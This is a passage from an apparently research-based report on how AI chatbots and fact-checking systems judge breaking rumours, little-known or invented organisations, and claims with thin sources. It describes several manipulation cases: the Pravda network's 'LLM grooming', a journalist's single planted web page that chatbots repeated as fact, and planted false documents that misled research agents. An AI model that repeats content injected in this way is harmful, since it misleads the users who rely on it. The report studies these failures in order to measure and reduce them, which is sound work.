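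Chatbots gave wrong answers even after fact-checks were published, so publication isn't enough. A chatbot's search has to find the fact-check, and the model has to use it. Chatbots do use fact-checks when they find them. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarises research that relied on PolitiFact's verdicts, in which chatbots cited PolitiFact more than any other source. Most of the claims in that research were older than the test, so the answers were already online.

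If a chatbot gives fewer wrong answers after a fact-check is published, the fact-check may not be the reason. Other outlets may have covered the rumour in the meantime, or the company may have changed the model. Answers also vary by chance. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025) asked several sessions of the same chatbot identical questions on one day and recorded whether each answer supported a false claim. Sessions disagreed 17% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3% to 4% for three other chatbots. At Gemini's rate, about five in 30 answers would differ between two rounds of the same questions even if nobody had published anything in between.

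A tester could deal with most of this by asking each question several times in both rounds, including some false claims that nobody debunks between rounds, and saving the pages each answer cites. If only the answers about debunked claims improve, and they cite the fact-check, then the fact-check probably caused the improvement.

Repeating a rumour as fact is a mistake both before and after the fact-check. But "Nobody has confirmed this" may be the best possible answer before the fact-check and a poor one afterwards, so a test that scores it the same way in both rounds will give a cautious chatbot the wrong score in one of them.

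### Data voids and the Pravda network

Writing about search engines in 2019, Golebiewski and boyd described data voids, which are search topics with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones fill the results. Breaking news creates temporary voids, like the one about the dam on Monday morning. Attackers can also exploit voids. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) reports that a single page under an attacker's control can be enough to mislead a model that searches the web.

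The best-known dispute about voids concerns the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites that translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, spreading just 207 false claims. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network in 33% of their answers. It described a new tactic, "LLM grooming", in which propagandists flood the web so that models absorb false claims in training or find them through search. At least one developer has responded by removing known disinformation sites from its model's training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes. This helps keep false claims out of what the model learns, but it doesn't stop a chatbot from finding them in a live search.

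Alyukov and colleagues repeated the exercise in April 2025 and got very different results. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 in Manchester and Bern, with four sessions of each chatbot in each city. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers cited a Pravda site to support a false claim.

| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues |
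| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | Full set not published | 13, all published |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malicious | Neutral yes-or-no questions |
| Main result | 33% repeated false claims | 5% supported false claims |

The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the gap. A malicious prompt might ask a chatbot to write an article that presents the false claim as fact, while a neutral question only asks whether it is true. NewsGuard defends its leading and malicious prompts as "a feature, not a bug", because some people come to chatbots to confirm what they already believe and others want help producing propaganda. That is a fair reason to test such prompts, but it also means that the 33% is not an estimate of how often ordinary questions get false answers. Alyukov and colleagues add that NewsGuard mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that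 flagged it as disinformation, which would make the figure too high even for its own prompts.

The timing may matter too. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, which had been out for about a month when the later test was run. A chatbot could have found that report, or news stories about it, so the earlier test may have helped to fill the voids before the later one.

#### Were the citations due to gaps?

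Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids. Three of their questions were about widely debunked stories, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers cited a Pravda site. All 34 citations came from narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The researchers argue that successful grooming would show up in answers to all kinds of questions.

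This is good evidence that gaps matter, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. A network that floods the web would have the most effect where nobody else has written anything, so both explanations predict the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could target particular gaps, but they doubt that this one does, because the network translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. The citations are also a better test of search than of training, since a model could learn a false claim in training and repeat it without a link.

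The products differed widely, which the averages don't show. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini never cited a Pravda site, Grok-2 did so six times, and Copilot did so 28 times, in 35% of its answers to the narrower questions. All four had access to the same web, so a data void can't be the whole explanation, and the choice of search results must matter too. Most of the answers with Pravda links warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation, but about a third of those that didn't endorse the claim presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". The 416 answers came from 13 questions, so they cover only 13 topics.

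#### When chatbots stopped refusing

NewsGuard's regular audits use false claims that are spreading at the time, so they are closer to the first hours of a story. In June 2025, NewsGuard (2025) found that 11 chatbots had a fail rate of 40%, counting both false claims and refusals to answer as fails. It also observed that reliable information about that month's breaking news had often been scarce or late.

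Two months later, NewsGuard reported that 35% of chatbot answers contained false claims, up from 18% a year earlier. Claude had the lowest rate, at 10%, and Perplexity had the largest increase, from zero to 46% (Euronews, 2025). *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, beSpacific's summary of the audit, reports that refusals fell from 31% to zero over the same year, as chatbots gained live web access.

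If the remaining answers were debunks, those rose too, from 51% to 65%. Under the June definition, which counts refusals as failures, the fail rate would have fallen from 49% to 35%. The change can therefore be read as a near-doubling of falsehoods or a clear improvement, depending on how harmful one considers a refusal. Any trend is rough because the claims differ from audit to audit. In January 2026, the share of false claims was just over 28%, based on ten new claims (NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026)).

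### The NPR test of 2026

In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard ran a test that was more open about its scoring. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access two questions about each narrative, a neutral one ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). NPR then compared the answers to these 30 questions with NewsGuard's fact-checks.

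The chatbots debunked the false narratives about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six corrected the question. The first page of search results left false narratives unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context.

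An answer counted as a debunk only if it opened with a correct yes or no or a challenge to the premise, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. This rule seems right for a story that NewsGuard had already debunked. But on the morning a story first appeared, it would fail an answer that opened with "nobody has confirmed this", even if no better answer was possible.

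Most of the narratives were probably weeks or months old when NPR asked about them, and NewsGuard had written a fact-check of every one. The results are an encouraging sign that chatbots use debunks well, but they don't show how the chatbots would have done before the debunks existed. They would probably have had more difficulty then. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed than when it succeeded. NPR also cites a working paper by the political scientist Morgan Wack, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

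### What a checker should do in the first hours

For the dam rumour, the checker should say which parts nobody has confirmed, date the verdict, and check again later.

An answer that calls a claim unconfirmed is more useful if it also describes the evidence for the claim. A reader who sees "One post and copies of it, with no statement from the water company" knows how thin the evidence is and what would settle the matter. The answer's conclusion also has to reflect the warning. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes tests in which researchers changed one fact in a question about the day's news. Gemini 3 Pro detected the false premise 80% of the time but gave the right final answer only 55% of the time.

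Dating a verdict keeps later events from making it wrong. Lu and Setiawan recount that in April 2020 Facebook treated as false the claim that people had made the COVID-19 virus in a laboratory, and removed posts that repeated it. Facebook reversed this in May 2021, when the idea had begun to attract serious attention. It wouldn't have needed to reverse a verdict that there was no good evidence for the claim as of April 2020.

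Telling a model the date doesn't reliably stop it from using later evidence. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) tested six models on 1,913 Japanese claims, and only some of the models responded to a stated reference time. It is safer for the system to remove evidence from after that date and to save the time of each search with the verdict.

#### When to look again

Chatbots can use new reports quickly once they exist. In the main part of the Stanford HAI study, six chatbots answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories, and the best were right about 95% of the time. More than 70% of the errors happened because the chatbot found nothing relevant or answered from a different source on the same topic. Some publishers also restrict access. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, which the researchers link to the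 BBC's limits on automated copying. So a particular checker can miss a report that has been public for hours.

None of these studies follows a checker that revisits its own verdicts. The closest test is *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models judge the same claims with evidence from three points in time. The first edition has 4,392 claims about 737 world news events from November 2025. A model wrote the claims, and people reviewed them and decided for each date whether the evidence was enough. If it wasn't, the correct answer is "Ambiguous", which corresponds to "insufficient" in this report. The table gives the accuracy of some of the 18 models tested, with a simple baseline calculated from the labels.

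| Verifier | Evidence up to three days before | Up to the headline day | Up to three days after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "Ambiguous" | 84.2% | 36.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8% | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7% | 76.3% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.4% | 78.5% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7% | 79.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.7% | 66.9% | 69.4% |

Qwen3-235B did best with full evidence but was much less reliable with little. It gave a decisive verdict on at least a fifth of the claims that the early evidence left open, even assuming it misjudged every claim that the evidence did settle. The same calculation puts the minimum for Llama-3.3-70B at more than 70%. GPT-5.2 was a few points less accurate than GPT-5.1 with later evidence, but far better at withholding a verdict until that evidence was available. All of these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, but a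 developer choosing a verifier for breaking news would want scores for both early and full evidence.

In LiveFact, 2,100 claims became decidable between the first date and the end of the headline day, and only 109 more did in the next three days. This suggests that for major world news, a second check the same evening would catch most of what changes. Rumours may take longer. LiveFact's events come from trending stories on Google News, and a model invented the false claims, so they lack the difficulty that Glockner and colleagues found in real misinformation. The benchmark also skips the first hours of an event, because its earliest evidence is from before the event and the next set covers the whole headline day.

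For the dam, a record of dated verdicts could look like this.

| Checked | Verdict | Basis | Next check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 09:00 | insufficient | One post and copies of it | Monday 12:00 |
| Monday 12:00 | insufficient | Radio report of an inspection, no result yet | Monday 18:00 |
| Monday 18:00 | refuted | The inspection found no crack | Thursday |

Checking again is worthwhile even if the water company publishes nothing, because silence becomes stronger evidence over time that the dam didn't crack. Suppose that if the dam had cracked, the chance of finding no reliable report either way would be 95% after an hour, 40% after six hours and 2% after two days. If it hadn't cracked, the chances would be 98%, 90% and 60%. Starting from even odds, silence lowers the probability of a crack to 49% after an hour, 31% after six hours and 3% after two days. For an event that nobody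 would have reported anyway, like the village meeting without minutes, waiting provides almost no evidence.

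## New and little-known organisations

Engineers will inspect a dam within hours of a rumour that it has cracked, but nobody may ever check how many patients a small charity has treated. The charity's claim to have treated 400 people rests on its own website, but the claim still passes a grounding check, and it also passes an attribution check if the text cites the website.

### Attribution and corroboration

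In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) call a statement *s* attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*". They call this standard Attributable to Identified Sources. The statement must make sense on its own once the listener knows when it was made. "It has treated 400 patients" doesn't, because the listener can't tell what "it" refers to. If the statement is about a charity, the checker first has to fill in the charity's name. The listener needs the date because a figure that is right in November may be out of date by March.

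"According to its website, the charity has treated 400 patients" is correct even if the real number is 40. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave source quality out of their definition and suggest measuring it separately. They assume that whoever builds the system can select trustworthy sources, but there is little to select from when there are only three documents about the charity.

Corroboration needs at least two independent sources. Suppose the claim about the 400 patients starts with a 50% probability, and the charity would publish that figure 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it weren't. Finding it on the website raises the probability to 75%. A newspaper report that copies the website leaves it at 75%, because the reporter would have printed the same number whether or not it was true. Suppose instead that the reporter had inspected the clinic's records, and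 would report 400 patients 60% of the time if the figure were true and 5% of the time if it weren't. A report of 400 would then raise the probability to 97%.

The charity's own page is still good evidence for some claims.

| Claim | Can the charity's own page settle it? | Who could corroborate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its address | Nearly always, since a wrong one would cost it visitors and letters | The official register |
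| Its stated aims | Yes, because publishing them is what makes the claim true | Nobody needs to |
| 400 patients treated | No | An auditor who has seen the records |
| It is the most trusted clinic in town | No | Someone else's survey of patients |
| It holds a national grant | No | The ministry that awarded it |

Fact-checkers can ask whether the charity would gain from a false answer. The register may also be less independent than it looks. If officials copied the address from the charity's application form, the register and the website count as one source for it, because both got it from the charity.

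Chatbots seem to rely on what organisations say about themselves, even when judging their reputation. BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain described one study in an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. When people asked ChatGPT for the best product of some kind, about 44% of the time it cited a company blog post that ranked that same company first. Germain was quoting from memory and didn't name the study, so the figure is rough.

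### How well Wikipedia supports its own claims

Finding a claim on Wikipedia doesn't guarantee that a source supports it either. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to check claims in 1,485 articles about people, including everyone in the FActScore study. The model found no support in the body of the article for 19.3% of the claims in introductions, and no support in the cited sources for 26.5% of the claims in the body. In a pilot on 160 claims, the model agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

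The second figure may be too high, because Walden and colleagues could check only sources that are free to read online, and many articles rely on printed books or paywalled pages. Editors also often put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it. But the study left out sentences with no citation, and the researchers suspect that including them would have made the result worse.

FActScore can therefore rate a claim "supported" because it matches a Wikipedia sentence, even if the source cited for that sentence doesn't confirm it. For a small organisation, the citation may also lead back to the organisation's own website, which makes Wikipedia and the website a single source. A study of biographies can't measure that risk.

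### What is on record about obscure subjects

Saeed and Razniewski chose 133 websites for the LLMpedia audit, from encyclopedias, government sites, academic publishers and news agencies. These websites had nothing usable on 28.2% of the subjects without a Wikipedia page. Such a list keeps out many bad pages, but it would also exclude the charity's website and probably the local newspaper. At best, only the register entry would be left.

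The list often failed on better-known subjects too. It provided no usable evidence for 99 of the 567 subjects in the random sample that have a Wikipedia page (17.5%). Much of the 28.2% may therefore come from the choice of websites and the search rather than from a real lack of documents.

Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) built an older benchmark, *WildHallucinations*, from 7,917 names that came up in real conversations with chatbots, including small businesses such as Jeyam Driving School. They collected up to ten web pages on each name, asked 15 models to write a paragraph about it, and checked the claims with FActScore's method. For 52% of the names, none of the collected pages came from Wikipedia. All eight models in one comparison did worse on these names than on the others, even two that could search the web. The measure was strict, since a single unsupported claim made the whole paragraph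 a failure.

Thin sources may explain part of that gap. The researchers reviewed the claims marked as unsupported for 50 names and found that 19% to 27% of them, depending on the model, weren't the model's mistakes. They didn't report this share separately for names without a Wikipedia page. If the check wrongly marks more claims when less has been written about a subject, the models did better on obscure subjects than it appeared.

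Zhao and colleagues also removed names with more than one meaning and names left with no web pages after cleaning. This makes the benchmark more reliable, but a new organisation may well have one of these problems.

Neither LLMpedia nor WildHallucinations reports results for newly founded organisations, so applying their findings to the charity means inferring from results on obscure subjects in general. The charity is probably a harder case than most of those subjects, because it may be too new to appear in a model's training data.

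### Two organisations with one name

Suppose the charity is called Harbour Health, and an older organisation of the same name, founded in 2011 in another city, holds a national grant. A search for the name returns pages about the older organisation. The verifier then marks the grant as supported and the claim that Joan Pettifer founded the charity as refuted, because those pages name a different founder. Both verdicts follow correctly from the pages, which describe the wrong organisation.

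When a new charity shares its name with a better-known organisation, most search results will usually be about the better-known one. If 100 pages contain the name and only three are about the charity, a search that picked five pages at random would miss all three 86% of the time. A search engine that ranks popular pages higher would probably miss them more often.

LLMpedia's check is vulnerable to this problem because it searches only for the subject's name. Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge a related weakness in how they built the encyclopedia, which is that their software can tell the ACL in the knee from the Association for Computational Linguistics but may merge two places called Dresden. They don't report how often such merges happened, or how often the verifier received evidence about the wrong namesake.

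Filtering out ambiguous names is also difficult. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o for this, and found no ambiguous names when they checked 100 by hand. But one name in their error analysis is "Dongmei", a Chinese given name. The pages retrieved for it are about the Microsoft researcher Dongmei Zhang, and give different job titles for Zhang.

Adding the town or the founder's name to the search would help, unless the model invented those details. A registration number taken from the official register is safer because it belongs to only one organisation. The verifier could also list the details that a page and a claim share before giving a verdict. If they share only the organisation's name, the verdict should be "insufficient".

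### An organisation that does not exist

A model can also invent the charity itself. No source will mention it, so under LLMpedia's rule every claim about it gets the verdict "insufficient", just like a claim about a real charity with few records. Saeed and Razniewski haven't counted how many of LLMpedia's own subjects are invented.

An obvious remedy is to check first whether the organisation exists. *PICon* (2026), a method for testing whether AI characters give consistent answers, does this when a character mentions a new company. It generates the claim that the company "is a real organization", then separate claims about the details. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) prompts a verifier model to search the web and decide whether each named person, organisation or place is real. The model uses one label for things that seem "fabricated or incorrect"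 and another for things it can't verify, but the first label doesn't distinguish an invented charity from a real one with a wrong detail.

Experiments with invented names suggest that asking directly whether something exists makes a large difference. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names into 62,411 new ones and asked 23 models about them. The table shows how often some of the models failed to abstain when asked about invented festivals, conferences, works and other events. The models answered without searching.

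| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When did it start? | Where is it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |

GPT-OSS 20B rarely accepted an invented name when asked whether it was real, but usually gave a location when asked where it was. Like the location question, the claim "The charity has treated 400 patients" assumes that its subject exists. The models were answering questions rather than checking claims against evidence, so verifiers may behave differently.

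*HalluLens* comes closer to organisations, asking 13 models about 1,950 invented businesses, events and product brands, including a bookstore in Hong Kong called Storyhouse. The share of names that a model accepted as real ranged from 2.28% for Llama 3.1 405B to 77.98% for Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o at 18.74%. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the main results don't separate businesses from events and product brands. The paper also looks at whether the location of a business or event matters, but it contradicts itself, reporting that models accepted the fewest names in moderately well-known places and then explaining why they would invent the most there.

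#### Doubting a real charity

A model that rejects every unfamiliar name would do well on these tests but would wrongly reject the charity. Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on invented and real names, across different models and kinds of question. Abstention rates for invented names correlated at 0.78 with those for rare real names, but at only 0.31 with those for common ones. Llama 3.1 8B, which scores well in the table, was also among the models that abstained more often on common real names.

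Benchmarks can also misclassify unrecorded names as invented. PhantomBench treats a name as non-existent if it doesn't appear in a huge collection of text that ends in 2023. The charity opened in September 2026, so the benchmark could classify its name as non-existent. The researchers ran a web search on a subset of their names, which flagged 4.6% as existing. A complete official register is a better test, at least where the law requires organisations to register.

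Some models replace an unfamiliar name with a similar real one. Asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 12B said it was also known as the North Tarrytown train disaster and placed it in New York. Jung and Gonen read 64 answers in which models abstained and found that 11 still contained false or invented information about something related.

They also noticed that chatbots with web search often do better, probably because a search for an invented name returns no results. Search stops helping in this way once somebody publishes a page about the name.

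### One page written to mislead

Germain tested this in early 2026. He published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that doesn't exist. He also listed real reporters who had given permission and people he had made up.

Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews above its search results copied Germain's text almost word for word, while Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. Germain then wrote a second page about invented traffic police who were good at Hula-Hooping. When the Scientific American presenter searched for them during the interview, Google's AI Overview described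 a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who directed traffic with hoops.

Germain chose subjects nobody else had written about, so each page filled a data void. The accounts don't give the number of questions he asked or the share of answers that repeated the claims, so his test shows that one page can be enough to get a claim repeated, but not how often that happens. A grounding check that searched the web might well have labelled his hot dog record "supported", and a citation to his page would have passed an attribution check.

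Another reporter, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, tried to fool a chatbot into giving her Germain's title with an article about a later contest, but it still named him. He thinks this was because other pages had mentioned his claim by then, including a BBC article that called it false. If he is right, even a debunking can make the original page more prominent.

Gizmodo later found that Google's AI Overview no longer named him and that ChatGPT, when pressed, labelled the story misinformation, but by then the BBC had publicised the hoax. A false page about a small charity is unlikely to get the same attention.

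#### A controlled version

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured how false documents affect agents that search repeatedly and then write a report. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it, attributed to institutions that a model had also generated. They added these documents to the search results of two open-source agents, each running on three different models.

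No report adopted the false conclusion without the documents, but 54.7% did with one document. Adding more made little difference, and the rate peaked at 61.0% with three. Presentation mattered more. With three documents, the rate was 61.0% when they looked like research papers and 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. Gemini Deep Research adopted the conclusion less often with a single document, at 27%, but reached 54% with three. Its rate was only 8% when the institutions were designed to seem unimportant.

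Five models, including the three that the agents ran on, had recognised all of these documents as misleading when checking them individually, but Zhu and colleagues had kept only the documents that all five rejected. The result still suggests that a focused check could have exposed the falsehoods. However, these documents covered general research topics, which had authoritative sources to check against. There may be no such sources for checking a false page about the charity.

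The researchers also instructed an agent to confirm important claims with primary sources or independent evidence, and to qualify or leave out those with only weak support. This reduced the rate from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model.

That instruction would cause a problem for the charity even if an agent followed it perfectly. If a rival published a page claiming that the charity had closed after a fraud inquiry, requiring a second independent source would block that claim. It would also block the charity's figure of 400 patients, even if that figure is right. The verdict would be more useful if it included the source, such as "supported, but only by the charity's own website" or "supported, but only by one anonymous page".

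## How far a model's own knowledge can stand in for sources

When the documents don't settle a claim, a system can fall back on what the model learned in training. That won't help with the number of patients at a charity that opened after training ended, but it may well supply a detail about Vannevar Bush that the search missed.

### The arguments on each side

The case for falling back has three premises and a conclusion:

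1. Models have read more than any reference corpus holds.
2. Much of what they assert where the sources are silent is true.
3. A model's verdicts on such claims are right more often than guesses would be.
4. A system that discards those verdicts therefore loses information.

The first premise is clearly true of a fixed corpus such as a copy of Wikipedia, but less clearly true of a live web search, which can reach pages newer than the model. The second fits the hand checks by Hu and colleagues, who found that 70.5% of gpt-5-mini's statements and 94.5% of GPT-5.1's were true. But a verifier can't tell which statements are true from a high overall share, so the argument depends mostly on the third premise.

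The table shows how much, assuming that 80% of the open claims are true and that the verifier is right equally often about true and false ones.

| Verifier is right | Accepted claims that are true | Rejected claims that are false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of the time (a guess) | 80% | 20% |
| 63% of the time | 87% | 30% |
| 85% of the time | 96% | 59% |

A verifier that is right 63% of the time does add information, but 70% of the claims it rejects are true.

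Another argument for using the model's own knowledge is that bad documents can make its verdicts less accurate. Usmanova and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 did far better on AVeriTeC without documents than with weak search results. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), models mostly rejected misinformation when they saw no evidence, but deceptive evidence cut their accuracy by 44% to 83% on the hardest version of the test. These results are a good reason not to let one bad page override a well-founded prior verdict, but they are weaker support for relying on the model when there are no pages at all.

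There are two main objections to using a model's own knowledge in place of sources. Subjects with few sources to check against probably also had few documents in the training data, so the model's knowledge is weakest where sources are scarce. And if the verifier learned from the same pages as the model that wrote the text, it may have learned the same mistakes.

### Stored but hard to recall

The first objection is partly right. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and asked it to supply the missing name or date. They then asked about the fact in several ways without the passage. The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but couldn't reliably recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning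 first.

The results for Gemini 3 Pro show how much popularity matters.

| Facts from Wikipedia pages | Most-viewed fifth | Least-viewed fifth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled directly, of those stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled with reasoning, of those stored | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Scarcity thus affected recall much more than storage, and reasoning recovered much of the loss. A verifier may have an easier task than these figures suggest, because it sees the claim and only has to recognise it as true. Calderon and colleagues found that models could often pick an answer from a list when they couldn't produce it themselves. But a true-or-false verdict is harder than a choice from a list, because there are no alternatives to compare.

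But even the least-viewed facts in this test were on Wikipedia. The results suggest that a strong model can often replace a Wikipedia page that the search missed, but the test didn't cover records that exist only on paper, such as Shona council records. A model also can't replace a document that nobody has written. Reasoning doesn't solve this, since it recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that models hadn't stored, compared with 40% to 65% of those they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

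### Fact-checking without retrieval

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, March 2026) is the broadest test of the third premise. It compares 18 methods on nine datasets with about 52,700 claims. Besides AVeriTeC and WildHallucinations, the most relevant datasets here are PopQA, which covers subjects from very popular to very obscure, and X-Fact, which contains fact-checked claims in 25 languages. The other five mostly contain simple statements, such as which country a city is in, or claims about well-known subjects.

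The methods fall into three groups. The simplest asks the model for a short explanation and a verdict of true or false. Others use token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigns to each word or part of a word in the claim. The rest, including the paper's own method, INTRA, mostly train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal states.

A language model processes a claim in layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers. INTRA combines the lists in a layer, giving some more weight than others, and a probe uses the result to estimate the probability that the claim is true. INTRA does this for each of the middle layers (11 to 22 in Llama 3.1 8B) and combines the probabilities into one score. This takes 0.06 seconds per claim, compared with 0.95 seconds for a method that searches Google first.

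The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4.1 as a stronger reference model.

| Method | PopQA | WildHallucinations | AVeriTeC | X-Fact | Average of all nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the claim's words | 78.2 | 70.0 | 67.4 | 53.5 | 71.6 |
| Stated verdict | 72.8 | 73.8 | 62.9 | 51.9 | 74.7 |
| INTRA | 89.3 | 73.5 | 66.7 | 57.1 | 77.7 |
| Stated verdict after a search | 72.8 | 71.0 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 77.7 |
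| GPT-4.1, stated verdict, no search | 84.7 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 62.8 | 84.0 |

These figures are ROC-AUC scores, not accuracy. ROC-AUC is the percentage chance that a method rates a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing scores 50 and a perfect method scores 100. If GPT-4.1 gave only true-or-false verdicts, as the prompt required, its score is also the average of the share of true claims it accepted and the share of false claims it rejected. In that case, its scores on PopQA and X-Fact correspond roughly to the last two rows of the earlier table.

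#### A doubtful comparison

The published X-Fact scores for the three small models with a search are probably a copying error, because each is identical to the same model's score on Common Claims, a different dataset. These scores put Llama with a search ahead of GPT-4.1 without one, by 73.3 to 62.8, and the other two small models, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini, also reach 73.0. The study's second metric, PR-AUC, reflects how many of the claims a method flags are really false. The small models' PR-AUC scores with a search are also identical on the two datasets, and they put GPT-4.1 ahead on X-Fact, at 71.5 against 66 to 67. The study's tables contain at least one other error of this kind, as one lists GPT-4.1's PR-AUC values as ROC-AUC.

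AVeriTeC is a safer comparison. Searching raised the three small models' scores from 53–63 to 72–77, about level with GPT-4.1 without a search. Published fact-checks may have helped both the small models and GPT-4.1.

#### What the scores establish

The third premise holds for GPT-4.1 on most of these datasets, and current models are much stronger. Results are far less encouraging on the multilingual dataset X-Fact, where the small models' stated verdicts scored only 51 to 57 without a search, and INTRA scored 57 to 59. Refusals may explain some of this, because up to 58% of the replies for languages other than English were refusals or similar.

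INTRA's score of 89.3 on PopQA overstates how well it works, because the researchers trained it on other PopQA claims. Llama had also generated those claims, so it was judging its own text. Without PopQA and the doubtful X-Fact scores, INTRA and the search-based method tie at 79.0 with Llama. That is impressive for a method that reads no documents, but with the other two models, INTRA trailed the search-based method across all nine datasets, by 5.4 points with Ministral and 7.0 with Phi-4-mini.

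PopQA's average also hides differences between popular and obscure subjects. Token probabilities did badly on the rarest subjects, where stated verdicts did comparatively well. INTRA did well at every level of popularity, but PopQA measures popularity by Wikipedia page views, so even its rarest subjects have a Wikipedia page.

None of the nine datasets directly tests the case where a system would fall back on the model's own knowledge. Their claims have labels because somebody found evidence or built the claim from a known fact. WildHallucinations takes its labels from a two-label grounding check, so a verifier that correctly recognised a true claim missing from the collected web pages would be marked wrong. A better test would take claims that the reference corpus neither supports nor refutes, establish whether they are true from printed records or by asking the people involved, and then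 compare the answers with the model's verdicts.

### Estimating confidence without sources

A system that falls back also needs to know how far to trust each verdict. There are four common ways to estimate this:

- Ask the model to state its confidence as a number.
- Ask about the claim several times and count how often the verdicts agree, as Sun and colleagues did to sort prior verdicts into their four states.
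- Read the probability that the model gives to the word "true" or "false" in its reply, or to the words of the claim itself.
- Train a probe on the model's internal states.

All four can mislead. For example, a model may give an unusual name a low probability even when it's correct, and probes may not work on new kinds of claims. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) found in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that common probes transferred poorly and sometimes did worse than asking the model. They also found that models represent some statements as neither true nor false, and built a probe with that third option. Such a probe might eventually help a system recognise claims that the model can't judge.

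Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that claims with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers group claims by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting larger groups more. This average is called the expected calibration error, and lower is better. A model can be calibrated without separating true claims from false ones, for example if it gives every claim 50% confidence and half are true. Researchers therefore also use ROC-AUC to check whether true claims get higher confidence than false ones.

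#### Rare subjects

A model's confidence often doesn't fall as subjects become more obscure. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether products that models recommended were really in a shop's catalogue. On Amazon data, the share that were in the catalogue fell from 52.1% for popular items to 28.2% for obscure ones with Mistral, and from 50.0% to 40.0% with Claude, but the average stated confidence of both models hardly changed. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found a related pattern in commercial models, which were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones.

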